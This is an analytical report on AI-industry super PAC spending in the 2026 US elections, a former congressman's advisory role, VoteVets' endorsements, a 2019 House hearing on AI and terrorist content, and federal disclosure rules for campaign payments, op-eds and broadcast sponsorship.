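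In Florida's 25th District, the two networks opposed each other again. Think Big spent about $260,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 supporting Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Public First did better in Nebraska, where it spent about $274,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, who kept his seat.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. These losses are weak evidence of how much power AI money has, because Republicans did badly generally. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham was probably hurt by both the bad night for Republicans and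 the anger over data centres, and we cannot tell from the results whether the ads themselves lost her votes or saved some.

AI money had become something to campaign against. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account. Most of the ads were about data centres, living costs or corruption, but one in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout over her support from an AI super PAC. It is hard to imagine a similar ad about Fairshake in 2024. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to keep campaigning on tech accountability, so it has an interest in making the message look successful.

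Across the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of that. According to Citation Needed, half of the network's spending supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed one Democrat, Bores. The network spent nothing against Republicans.

### AI money and the House Democrats' commission

House Democrats have been preparing their own AI policy. In December 2025 their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined because of their committee positions. In the announcement, published by Lofgren's office, Lieu promised to support innovation while "ensuring sensible guardrails are in place".

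The choice of members drew immediate criticism. Sludge (2025), an outlet that covers money in politics, wrote that the members had some of the deepest ties to AI and large technology companies among House Democrats, citing their shareholdings, donations and support for deregulation bills. A month later, the Revolving Door Project (2026) and other groups wrote to Jeffries that the appointments would make it harder for Democrats to campaign on AI regulation. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described the dispute as part of a wider split over whether the party should challenge technology companies or court them.

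Goldstein (2026) wrote *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* for The Lever less than three weeks after his article on Rose. He reviewed campaign finance records and found that the five members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. He wrote that the spending "seems intended to shape the party's policy response to AI".

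"AI-linked" money can come from people who want opposite things. Foushee received about $1.6 million in support from Jobs and Democracy, part of the network that favours stronger rules. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer, but Transformer's list of Think Big's spending, which accounts for its entire $18.79 million, includes none of the five commission members. The findings show that people with a stake in AI policy wanted these Democrats in office, but not that the money reflected a single industry position or changed any member's views.

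The commission has become more important since the election. The Miami Herald reported that Lieu had said it would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year".

### Why recruit a former Democratic congressman?

Goldstein speculates that Leading the Future may have wanted Rose as a link to senior Democrats. He cites no document or insider to support this.

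It is plausible, though, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a law overriding state AI rules would normally need support from both parties. Leading the Future was also seeking Democratic votes with money that came partly from Trump's supporters, as its critics kept pointing out. A former Democratic congressman and wounded veteran could make its case to Democrats who would be wary of Andreessen or Lonsdale. By June 2026, when Democrats already looked likely to win Congress, an introduction to them would have been more useful.

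But the group already had a route to the party's leaders through Vlasto, who had worked for Schumer, the top Democrat in the Senate. It might have wanted Rose for more ordinary work, such as advising on which Democrats to support or helping to argue for AI in public. Public First also has a former Democratic congressman, Carson, among its leaders, so both sides evidently find experience in the House useful. Carson speaks openly for his network, but it is still not known what Rose does for Leading the Future.

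## What has Rose said about AI, and did his view change?

In 2019, Rose criticised social media companies for relying on AI to remove terrorist content instead of hiring more people. In 2026, he wrote hopefully about AI's uses in a Washington Reporter op-ed. The two positions are compatible, since he also said in 2019 that AI could do many complex tasks. A change in his view of regulation would matter more. He once wanted an independent body to hold social media companies to a standard, and he now advises a group that favours lighter rules for AI. But neither sentence Goldstein quotes from the op-ed is about regulation.

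### The two hearings of June 2019

Goldstein's quotation from 2019 comes from a hearing Rose chaired on June 25 of that year. The official transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Counterterrorism* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2020), lists three witnesses. Alex Stamos directed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies misuse of the internet. Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown University, and Julian Sanchez was a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

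Goldstein wrongly describes this as a hearing "with tech executives". Stamos had been Facebook's chief security officer, but he had left ten months earlier. The executives testified the next day, before the full committee. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Examining Social Media Companies' Efforts to Counter On-Line Terror Content and Misinformation* (2020), the witnesses were Monika Bickert of Facebook, Nick Pickles of Twitter, Derek Slater of Google and Nadine Strossen, a law professor. Bennie Thompson chaired that hearing, and Rose was one of 26 members who attended.

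The mistake is easy to make because Rose used almost the same phrase on both days. He complained of "libertarian, technocratic elitism" on June 25 and reversed the two adjectives on June 26. Goldstein's quotation also differs from the transcript by a few words, but the meaning is the same. Neither error affects the quotation's value as evidence of Rose's opinion.

### What Rose objected to

Three months before the hearings, a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook's software did not detect the attack. The company estimated that users tried to upload copies 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours. Rose said 300,000 attempts succeeded.

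Rose's main complaint was about staffing. After the attack, he had asked the companies how much they spent on screening for terrorist content and how many people they assigned to it. He said they would not give "a straight answer" and instead told him there was no reason to hire 50,000 people when they had AI. The Benton Institute's *Artificial intelligence can't solve online extremism issue, experts tell House Counterterrorism Subcommittee* describes a similar claim, which lawmakers doubted, that AI would one day find and remove extremist content "without any human moderation".

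The companies claimed less than that in public. Bickert told the full committee that Facebook relied on its products, staff and partnerships, and Pickles said the work "isn't just AI". Rose may have heard bolder claims in private, since he had been talking to the companies for months. Stamos, who had worked at one of them, agreed that they were "hyping" the technology.

Rose was also suspicious of the companies' claim that they took down 99% of terrorist content. Facebook had reported that, of the "terrorist propaganda" it acted on, it found 99.3% before any user complained. Stamos explained that such figures count only the posts a company eventually acted on. If Facebook removed 1,000 posts and had found 993 of them itself, it could report 99.3% whether it had missed ten other posts or ten thousand.

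The witnesses largely shared Rose's doubts about what AI could do. Stamos compared the best machine learning to "a crowd of millions of preschoolers", who could sort a mountain of sweets by colour but could not explain the plot of *Ulysses*. Sanchez said that even better software might not be able to tell whether someone had posted a video of an atrocity to condemn it or to celebrate it, because the footage is the same. Extremists also adapt to the filters. The Christchurch gunman's supporters altered his video until it passed them.

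But the witnesses did not think people could do the work without AI. Facebook took more than 4 billion enforcement actions in the first quarter of 2019, or about 500 a second, many of them against spam. Stamos called AI "a critical part of doing it at scale", though he thought people had to make most of the hard decisions. Rose overstated the case when he called the work "a personnel problem", because no company could hire enough people to make 500 decisions a second. His request for more staff was more reasonable. Stamos said Facebook could always invest more, although it had approved his own requests to recruit investigators.

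### What he wanted Congress to do

Rose asked Stamos whether the law should set a ratio of screeners to users, and suggested 20 to 1. The number was presumably just an illustration, since one screener for every 20 users would mean 100 million screeners on a platform with 2 billion users. He added that the screeners should not be "underpaid, overworked contractors".

Rose then asked whether Congress should make the companies develop an industry standard and have an independent body enforce it. Stamos preferred a French proposal for a self-regulatory agency that would involve democratic governments and hold companies to their own rules. He also warned that the US Constitution protects almost all of this speech. Rose replied that he meant only terrorist content, such as an appeal to join al-Qaeda or another group on the State Department's list. Sanchez said that even praise of al-Qaeda is protected.

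Facebook, Twitter, Google and Microsoft had set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism two years earlier to share technology for finding terrorist material. Rose called it "a joke" on the first day. On the second, he got the three companies to confirm that it had no full-time employees and no premises. He then pointed out that the Adhesive and Sealant Council, a trade association in Maryland, had an office and a staff of five.

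The Benton Institute's *Tech giants pressed in House hearing on policing extremist content* credits Rose with some of the sharpest criticism at the hearing. The Counter Extremism Project's *House Homeland Security Committee Takes Aim at Tech Industry's Failure* quotes him telling the executives that Americans had every right to feel "you are not taking this seriously". His remarks suited the advocacy group's campaign, which wanted the government to step in if the companies could not agree on standards.

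Two days of hearings are a small sample of a two-year term in Congress. They show that Rose distrusted what large social media companies told him and was willing to regulate them, but they offer much less evidence of his opinion of AI in general, because he kept the discussion on terrorism. He told the witnesses that he was leaving out hate speech and that this was "very purposeful".

### The argument of the op-ed

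In the two sentences Goldstein quotes from the op-ed, Rose contrasts consumer technology built for "clicks and attention" with AI, which he says is tackling problems people "actually wanted technology to solve". Goldstein presents the op-ed as a warning to lawmakers not to dismiss AI's potential.

He does not report which problems Rose had in mind, or whether Rose asked lawmakers to do anything specific. Those details would help show whether Rose was arguing for Leading the Future's policies. For example, asking lawmakers to override state AI laws would match the group's main aim exactly, but asking them to fund medical research would have little to do with it.

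Rose's contrast between the last generation of technology and AI is weaker than it sounds, because AI made the earlier products so good at winning clicks. Stamos said at Rose's hearing that online advertising works because machine learning helps advertisers reach the people "more likely to click". Most recommendation engines, the systems that choose what a user sees next, also use machine learning. They predict what people will want from their past behavior, but Stamos pointed out that they cannot determine whether it is good for those people. Buchanan added that companies use these engines to keep people on the platform.

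Rose may have meant only newer AI, such as chatbots and systems that write software. His contrast would then make more sense, since many people pay for these tools to get a job done. But it would be a contrast between two sets of products, and a company could still use the newer technology to hold people's attention. The companies also overlap, since Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook, and both develop AI.

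Applying AI to a problem people want solved doesn't mean AI will solve it. In 2019, the Republican Mark Walker told Rose's subcommittee that American universities were researching AI for health care, pharmaceuticals and transport, all of which most people would call worthwhile. People also wanted technology to remove terrorist videos, and companies were already using AI to do it, but Rose complained at the time that it didn't work well enough.

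### Did he change his mind?

Goldstein suggests that Rose's views have shifted by comparing Rose's scepticism about content moderation with a general remark he made about AI's uses. The two positions are compatible, since a person can doubt that software understands propaganda and still expect it to help find new drugs.

There is good evidence that Rose saw it this way in 2019. He opened the hearing by saying, "We all know that AI can perform a myriad of tasks." In his prepared statement, he added that some were complex and had once required a human. Goldstein quotes neither remark, and both make the supposed shift look smaller.

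Some of Rose's remarks do support the opposite view. He told the witnesses they agreed that, as far as anyone could see, AI "will never be good enough". The next day he said that AI alone could not solve the problem, "and not into the future". These predictions are more pessimistic than his prepared statement, where he called the technology "not yet up to the task". They also go further than the witnesses had, who mostly described the limits of AI at the time. But Rose was still talking about terrorist content, and in the same exchange he said that "AI will get better" and that the people trying to evade it would too.

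If he has become more optimistic since then, he has had good reason to, because the experts' view in 2019 was out of date by 2026. Today's chatbots can easily explain the plot of *Ulysses*, which the AI of 2019 could not do. Stamos told the subcommittee that judgements about cultural context were "completely beyond current capabilities", but language models now make many such judgements, though not always well.

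Rose's view seems more likely to have really changed on regulation. In 2019, he did not accept the companies' assurances and said that Congress "must do more to hold them accountable". He probably would not have been comfortable then with Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, who had pushed for stricter rules on AI companies.

Even so, Rose's principles might not have changed. His 2019 proposals would have governed how social media companies screened content, but would not have restricted AI development. They were also federal, and Leading the Future says it wants a federal standard. Rose might believe that social media companies needed strict rules because they had ignored a known danger, and that AI developers have not. His criticism of "clicks and attention" in the op-ed suggests that his opinion of social media companies has not softened much.

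### A changed mind or advocacy?

Rose could also have written the op-ed to help Leading the Future, whatever his own views were. No source shows that the group asked him to write it, helped him with it or paid for it. Or he may have believed what he wrote and helped the group by writing it, since people often advise organisations they agree with.

The order of events can't show whether the advisory role changed Rose's view. Even if he became an adviser a month before writing the op-ed, he might have adopted the group's views because of the role, or the group might equally have approached him because he already held them. AI also improved enormously between 2019 and 2026, so someone with no connection to the industry could have become more hopeful about AI too.

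Statements from before Leading the Future existed would be better evidence. If Rose had praised AI in 2022 or 2023, the group could not have been the reason. An explanation from him would also help, especially if he mentioned the 2019 hearing and said what had changed since. A draft from the group's staff, or passages that closely matched its publications, would instead suggest that he was delivering its message.

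The most revealing evidence of Rose's views would be a public disagreement with the group he advises, because he would then probably be giving his own opinion. Repeating the group's position wouldn't show whether he believes it. Rose could be asked whether an independent body should hold AI developers to a safety standard, as he once proposed for social media companies and terrorist content.

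## Does VoteVets serve the AI industry's interests?

The published evidence gives little reason to think that VoteVets serves the AI industry's interests. Rose advises both VoteVets and Leading the Future, and one of VoteVets' large donors invests in companies that profit from AI, but no source shows that either connection affected which candidates VoteVets supported. The two candidates Goldstein names, Luke Bronin and Cait Conley, both called for federal rules on AI or data centres, and there is no sign that Leading the Future backed either.

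### VoteVets' structure and money

Two organisations use the name VoteVets. The VoteVets PAC is a political committee that mainly helps elect veterans of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The VoteVets Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that says it focuses on nonpartisan education and advocacy for veterans and their families. VoteVets describes the two as separate, although they share a website.

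The PAC is a hybrid of the two kinds of committee described earlier. It can give candidates limited sums from one account and spend unlimited sums on its own ads from another. It gave Bronin's campaign $10,000, according to Connecticut Public's *Larson, Bronin waging an ad war in waning weeks before primary* (2026), and used the second account to pay for its television ads supporting him.

The nonprofit also pays for election ads. In a January 2026 filing, the Action Fund reported spending about $306,000 on one congressional candidate, Zach Beecher. Like Build American AI, it does not have to name most of its donors, so an AI executive could give to it without the public finding out. No source suggests that any has, but the PAC's donor list cannot rule it out.

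Goldstein writes that VoteVets has built up $20 million for the 2026 elections, without saying how much of it belongs to each organisation. VoteVets says it spent $50 million in the previous election cycle.

VoteVets's best-documented backers are Democratic leaders. The Washington Examiner's *Veterans group backing Iowa Democrat’s Senate bid is bankrolled by Schumer-aligned PAC* covers a Senate primary in which VoteVets supported Josh Turek against Zach Wahls. Wahls accused Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, of trying to buy the election through VoteVets and put the spending at $6.7 million. Wahls had an obvious interest in saying so, but if his figure is right, VoteVets spent the equivalent of a third of Goldstein's $20 million on a single primary.

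Rose called Bronin "the right candidate at the right time for central Connecticut families" when VoteVets launched its ads for him. Goldstein's phrase "under Rose's watch" suggests that Rose also runs the group's election spending, but in the press releases he only defends its choices. Peter Kauffmann is a vice chair of the PAC.

### Luke Bronin in Connecticut

Connecticut's 1st District, centred on Hartford, is heavily Democratic. In the August 11 primary, Bronin, a former mayor of Hartford and a Navy veteran, challenged John Larson, a 14-term incumbent. The other two candidates, Jillian Gilchrest and Ruth Fortune, raised far less money. Bronin won easily, which effectively guaranteed him the seat, according to Hagen and Monk (2026), in *Luke Bronin defeats Rep. John Larson in CT 1st District primary*.

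VoteVets had spent just over $1 million on ads for Bronin by August 6, out of more than $2.5 million from all outside groups. Connecticut Public's *Burst of outside spending for Bronin, Larson in final weeks* (2026) notes that VoteVets rarely spends against a long-serving Democrat in a safe seat. The ad praised Bronin for fighting corruption in the military and promised that he would make big corporations "pay what they owe". It did not mention AI, but that is weak evidence either way, since Leading the Future's own ads often avoid the subject.

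Larson's side did bring up AI. Pazniokas (2026), in *Larson's first TV ad attacks Bronin, calls fight ideological*, reported that the ad said Bronin had the support of "tech billionaires, crypto bros, AI execs, data centers". When VoteVets announced its ads, Larson for Congress said in *Corporate Billionaires Spending Big Money Against Progressive Champion Larson* that Bronin's backers wanted an agenda that would benefit "billionaire AI executives".

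The campaign's most specific evidence was about a different group, Impact CT, which spent about $390,000 supporting Bronin and had said it was open to AI data centres. Neither Leading the Future nor Think Big is on Connecticut Public's list of outside groups. One group on the list, Time to Lead PAC, had spent about $273,000 but had reported only a $10,000 donation, from a union committee. Its next report was not due until after the primary, so voters could not tell who had paid for most of its ads.

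Luke Bronin's campaign platform, *Getting the Balance Right with Artificial Intelligence*, calls for a federal framework with clear standards for transparency and testing. He also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and better security at AI companies to prevent the theft of their models. He supports the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar minors from using chatbots. In February 2026, he told Axios that he wanted tax policies to spread the wealth AI creates (*Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns*).

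Leading the Future also wants a federal framework, but one that replaces state laws. Bronin praises Connecticut's new AI law and says Congress should build on it. He does not appear to say whether federal rules should override state ones, the question Leading the Future cares about most. Parts of his platform would suit the industry, such as keeping the United States ahead in AI development. Other parts clearly would not suit companies that sell chatbots, because they would lose every customer under 18.

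### Cait Conley in New York

New York's 17th District, in the Hudson Valley, was one of a handful of districts that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 but elected a Republican to the House. Conley, an Army veteran who worked on counterterrorism in the Biden administration, won the Democratic primary in June with more than 48% of the vote. WAMC's *Conley to face Lawler after winning NY-17 Democratic primary* (2026) reports that Beth Davidson, a county legislator, received 31% and Effie Phillips-Staley just over 15%. In November Conley defeated the Republican incumbent, Mike Lawler, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Cait Conley wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

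VoteVets had endorsed Conley by February 2026. Its cable ad before the primary said she would fight Trump's corruption, rein in immigration enforcement and bring down costs. Goldstein gives no separate figure for VoteVets' spending on her. He calls her opponents progressive, but WAMC uses that word only for Phillips-Staley, who came third.

Conley had a more direct tie to the AI industry than any Goldstein reports for VoteVets. The Intercept's *NY Democratic House Candidate Worked for Palantir Partners Pushing AI Border Surveillance* (2026) found that she had consulted for the defence contractors Primer, which sells AI software to government agencies, and Hidden Level, which monitors airspace for drones. Beth Davidson for Congress' *ICYMI* later put Conley's income from the two companies since January 2025 at $328,283, based on Conley's own disclosure, which covers the period up to April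 30, 2026.

Both companies are partners of Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale is linked to a donation to Leading the Future's network. This connects Conley to the super PAC only through a series of business relationships, and no source connects those relationships to VoteVets' decision to support her. VoteVets looks for candidates among veterans and national security experts. Some people with that background go on to work for defence technology companies, so VoteVets would probably support a few such candidates whatever its views on AI.

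Conley's campaign manager told The Intercept that Conley saw AI as "both an opportunity and a risk to the middle class", which commits her to very little. She has been clearer about data centres. In a July statement, *Cait Conley Issues Statement on Databank Phase II Datacenter in Orangetown*, she urged a local planning board to reject a proposed data centre until the board had studied its effects on residents. She also promised to work for national standards to protect residents from higher electricity bills.

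Mike Sacks, one of her primary opponents, wanted to go much further. He proposed a new agency to oversee AI companies, and civil and criminal liability for irresponsible development. His campaign page, Mike Sacks for Congress, also says that Lawler opposed federal oversight of AI. Sacks was attacking a rival, but if he was right about Lawler, VoteVets helped replace an opponent of AI regulation with someone who at least wants rules for data centres.

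### How much do the links show?

Rose's two roles could give the AI industry a way to influence VoteVets. Leading the Future cannot have placed him there, because he joined VoteVets before the super PAC existed. He could since have told VoteVets which candidates the AI industry liked, or argued for them himself, but no source reports that he did. Goldstein reports no payment from Leading the Future to VoteVets and no change in VoteVets' position on AI after Rose took the second role, either of which would be much stronger evidence of influence.

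Stephen Mandel, a VoteVets donor, shares an interest with the AI industry because he has invested in data centres and would probably gain if Congress made them easier to build. But Goldstein does not report how much Mandel gave VoteVets, or that he ever raised AI with the group. Many wealthy investors held AI-related shares by 2026, and the same argument would apply to any political group that took their money.

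Mandel also had closer connections to Bronin than the one through VoteVets. He funds The Connecticut Project, an advocacy group where Bronin worked as a paid consultant, and has given about $3.9 million to Impact CT's state committee since 2024. These donations suggest a broad interest in Connecticut politics, although Impact CT's openness to data centres fits his investments too. (The Connecticut Mirror, which wrote the article that Connecticut Public republished, told its readers that Mandel is one of its own donors.)

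He has also donated to The Bench, a political group that supported Bronin. A Lever report quoted by Larson for Congress says The Bench's PAC gave VoteVets $400,000 in May 2026, equal to 2% of Goldstein's $20 million. The Lever described The Bench as a billionaire-funded project of "corporate Democratic consultants". The donation is good evidence that VoteVets has ties to the party's centrists, but weak evidence that it serves the AI industry's interests.

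Kauffmann's outside work shows only an association with an industry other than AI. He speaks for a banking and credit card campaign that Goldstein calls "astroturf", meaning that it imitates a grassroots movement. That would matter if VoteVets took a position on card fees. The work is relevant to AI because it suggests that VoteVets lets senior people represent outside interests, so Rose's second role may not have needed any special arrangement.

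Goldstein also writes that several VoteVets candidates take "middle-of-the-road positions" on AI regulation compared with progressives, but he doesn't name them or quote their positions. Conley and Sacks fit the description, but moderates tend to hold moderate views on most subjects, and VoteVets has other reasons to choose them, including military service and their chances in swing districts. The industry would probably rather deal with Conley than with Sacks. This is another interest that VoteVets and the industry share, and they would share it even without any contact.

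### VoteVets' own record on AI

Goldstein reports that VoteVets has taken up AI policy only occasionally. In the example he gives, VoteVets went against the industry by opposing the use of "error-prone AI tools" to make up for staff cuts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Rose made a similar complaint about social media companies in 2019. Goldstein does not say when VoteVets objected. If it was after Rose began advising Leading the Future, the objection would be good evidence that his second role had not silenced the group.

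The objection was mostly about veterans' care, and VoteVets could make it while supporting light regulation of AI companies. Its 2025 campaign against Elon Musk is even weaker evidence of independence. Musk owns an AI company, but VoteVets attacked him over the Trump administration's cuts to veterans' services, and he is not among Leading the Future's reported donors.

The most recent items on VoteVets' news page, which runs to early September 2026, concern a monumental arch that Trump plans to build in Washington and the effect of the Iran war on prices. None of them mentions AI. Most of VoteVets' campaigns are about veterans, war or Trump, which is a simpler explanation for the omission than an attempt to help the AI industry by staying quiet about it.

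### The candidates each group supported

Goldstein said the two groups had not been on the same side in a Democratic race, and that still seems true after the November elections. News reports, campaign filings and the groups' own announcements show no Democrat whom both groups backed.

| Region | Supported by VoteVets | Supported by Leading the Future's network |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | Luke Bronin, Cait Conley, Chris Gallant, Maura Sullivan, Zach Beecher | Ritchie Torres, Yvette Clarke, Rob Menendez, Josh Gottheimer, Dan Koh |
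| South | Raymond Smith | Suhas Subramanyam, Jared Moskowitz |
| Midwest | Kristina Knickerbocker, Josh Turek | Jesse Jackson Jr., Melissa Bean |
| West | Dwayne Romero, Derek Tran | Val Hoyle, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo |

Neither list is complete. Leading the Future's network took part in many more races, and VoteVets endorses many candidates without buying ads for them, so both may have supported a candidate not in the table. They are unlikely to have shared many, because VoteVets wants veterans in office, while most of the Democrats on Leading the Future's list were already members of Congress and few are known for military service.

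The groups also want different results in November elections. Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, while Ballotpedia's *Endorsements by VoteVets* lists 54 endorsements, mostly from past elections and none of Republicans. Leading the Future's attempt to save Darline Graham's Senate seat, for example, went against VoteVets' aim of electing more Democrats.

A shared candidate would not prove much anyway. In 2024, VoteVets endorsed Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego for the Senate, and Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, also supported both. Goldstein does not mention this overlap, which is closer than any he reports for 2026. But Slotkin and Gallego were Democratic nominees in important Senate races, and a veterans' group and a crypto group could easily have chosen them for different reasons.

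### Andrabi's criticism

Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats asked whether VoteVets' candidates are also the AI lobby's choice. Andrabi compared VoteVets with other Democratic groups, suggesting that the "Israel lobby" may be using those groups as a "pass-through". A pass-through spends money on behalf of someone who wants to stay in the background.

The answer to Andrabi's question seems to be no for Bronin and Conley. The comparison with a pass-through is also weak, because nobody has shown that money went from Leading the Future to VoteVets. Leading the Future had little need for a pass-through in 2026, since it was already spending openly in Democratic primaries through Think Big. It might still have wanted a more popular name on its ads. A donation to VoteVets' nonprofit would be hard to trace, but Andrabi offers no evidence of such a donation.

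Justice Democrats' support for rival candidates doesn't make the question unreasonable. A voter who learned that someone promoting Bronin on television also advised an AI super PAC might well want to know whether the super PAC supported Bronin too. The super PAC's endorsements and FEC reports would answer most of that, and Bronin's platform would be a better guide to how he might vote on AI than Rose's advisory role.

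## Was anyone obliged to disclose the role, and would disclosure have mattered?

Federal law does not seem to have required anyone to tell Rose's readers or viewers that he advises Leading the Future. Campaign finance reports cover donors and direct payments, lobbying law exempts published articles, and the rules on paid television appearances mostly apply to broadcast stations, not cable networks. Journalists' own standards are stricter. Under them, an op-ed praising AI should mention that its author advises an AI super PAC, but a television segment about Democratic primaries is a closer call. Experiments suggest that disclosure would have made some readers trust the op-ed less, though it probably would not have changed many opinions about AI.

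### Following $100,000 from a donor to an op-ed

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a super PAC. The super PAC pays all of it to a consulting firm for advice on strategy, and the firm pays $60,000 of that to a former congressman. He advises the super PAC, writes an op-ed praising the donor's industry and talks about politics on cable news. Paying him through the firm can keep his name out of the public record. No source shows that Rose was part of such an arrangement.

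| Step | What the public can learn | Who must report it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor gives $100,000 to the super PAC | The donor's name, address, job and employer, with the date and amount | The super PAC, to the FEC | Federal Election Campaign Act |
| The super PAC pays the firm $100,000 | The firm's name and address, with the date, amount and purpose | The super PAC, to the FEC | Federal Election Campaign Act |
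| The firm pays the adviser $60,000 | Usually nothing | Usually nobody | FEC advisory opinion of 1983 |
| The adviser publishes the op-ed | Usually nothing about the payment | Usually nobody | Exemption for articles in the Lobbying Disclosure Act |
| The adviser appears on cable news | Usually nothing about the payment | Usually nobody | Sponsorship rules in the Communications Act, which mainly cover broadcast stations |

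The super PAC has to report the gift, as it does for everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, and the donor doesn't file anything. If the super PAC reports quarterly, a gift made on July 2 would normally become public in mid-October, so someone who read the op-ed in August could not yet have looked up the donor.

Campaign reports usually show payments to a consulting firm but not the firm's payments to others, largely because the FEC advised Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could leave out its media firm's subcontractors. In *Advisory Opinion 1983-25* (1983), the commissioners noted that their regulations did not address subcontractors or "ultimate" payees. It mattered to them that the firm's two principals held no staff position with the campaign. The firm also promised to keep records of its production and advertising costs for auditors. In the hypothetical case, then,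 the firm's books would show the $60,000, but the public would have no right to see them.

The opinion addressed one campaign's question, and another committee can rely on it only if its own facts are materially the same. A super PAC whose director also ran the consulting firm would have a much weaker case for relying on it.

Thirty years later, the FEC looked at ultimate payees again. The Federal Register's *Reporting Ultimate Payees of Political Committee Disbursements* (2013) lists three situations in which a committee must name the shop or supplier that was ultimately paid: when the committee reimburses someone for a purchase, when it pays a credit card bill, and when a candidate spends personal money on the campaign. The commissioners expressly declined to extend this requirement to subcontractors, which they said raised "different issues".

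As a result, the super PAC would have to name a printer if an employee spent $300 of her own money on printing and was reimbursed, yet it could leave out the former congressman who received $60,000 through the firm. The FEC's reasoning about credit cards partly explains the difference, since a card company only processes a payment, while a consulting firm normally does some work of its own. That reasoning applies poorly to a firm that mainly passes money along.

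Critics want the FEC to abandon the 1983 opinion. In *FEC should close campaign expenditure transparency loopholes*, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) calls the opinion a loophole and counts more than 570 campaigns that sent over half their spending to a single vendor in the 2020 elections. The figure shows how much spending the opinion could cover, but not how much anyone wanted to conceal, because a campaign that spends most of its budget on television may well buy all its airtime through one firm.

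Campaign Legal Center thinks the law already requires more disclosure when an intermediary firm is only a conduit. The group's *CLC v. FEC* describes its 2020 complaint alleging that Donald Trump's campaign routed hundreds of millions of dollars through two firms, American Made Media Consultants and Parscale Strategy. In May 2022 the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to pursue the complaint and then voted 4–2 to close it, according to the FEC (2024). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2024. It held that courts could not review the agency's choice about how to use its limited resources, so the judges did not decide whether the campaign should have named the subcontractors.

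The FEC could have done little about even a clear violation in 2026. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement or issue an advisory opinion, and it lost that quorum in spring 2025, before Leading the Future existed. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported on December 7 that it still had only two commissioners. More than 300 enforcement matters were pending, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate expected to vote that evening on two nominees who would restore the quorum. The agency's staff kept publishing committees' reports throughout, so the donor and the firm in the example would still have become public.

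### When an op-ed counts as lobbying

Goldstein describes the Washington Reporter op-ed as a warning to lawmakers, but under federal law an article is not a "lobbying contact", even if it is aimed at lawmakers. The definition in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act* covers communications to officials on a client's behalf about legislation, regulations and similar matters. It excludes anything in an article or speech "made available to the public", and anything said on radio, television or cable.

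The exemption makes some sense, because anyone can read and answer an op-ed, while a private call to a senator leaves no public trace. But readers can't tell from the article whether the author has a client.

An op-ed can still help make its author a lobbyist. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying activities over three months. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, explains that an exempt communication counts towards the 20% if it supports lobbying contacts.

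Suppose the adviser in the example works 100 hours for the super PAC in three months. He spends three hours phoning two members of Congress about an AI bill and 25 hours writing the op-ed. If the op-ed had nothing to do with the calls, lobbying took up 3% of his time and he is not a lobbyist. If he wrote it to support the calls, lobbying took up 28% of his time and he is a lobbyist. The firm would then have 45 days to register, assuming it earned more than $3,500 from the client for lobbying that quarter.

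Registration would put the client's name in a public database and could also expose a donor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* that a registration must identify affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying. The guidance limits this to organisations that actively take part in planning or directing the work, so merely donating is not enough. But the Act would not require even a registered lobbyist to mention the client in the op-ed.

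These rules do not cover people who work unpaid. The Act's definition of a lobbyist requires "financial or other compensation", and the guidance confirms that nobody has to register for a pro bono client. An unpaid former congressman could call old colleagues on a super PAC's behalf every day without registering. Goldstein does not report that Rose made any such calls.

Some cities regulate attempts to influence officials through the public. Wiley Rein's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025) notes that Baltimore requires registration once a group spends more than $1,000 on "grassroots activities", and that Seattle requires sponsors of larger indirect campaigns to register. Those laws concern local lobbying, so they probably would not cover an article about national AI policy, but they show that a legislature could require disclosure of paid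 public advocacy.

### Paid guests on television

Two sections of the Communications Act cover payments for broadcast material. Section 317, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Announcement of payment for broadcast*, requires a station that is paid to air something to say so at the time and name the payer. Section 507 covers payments the station might not know about. Congress added it in 1960, after disc jockeys had taken money from record companies to play their songs, a practice called payola. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) explains that both the person who pays for material to go into a programme and the person who accepts the money must disclose the payment before the broadcast, so that the station can tell its audience.

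The duty extends beyond station staff. Subsection (c) of the section, codified at *47 U.S.C. § 508*, requires anyone who supplies a programme, or material for one, to pass on what they know about such payments. According to a 2008 FCC notice in the Federal Register, the station must also use "reasonable diligence" to find out about sponsorship from the people it deals with directly.

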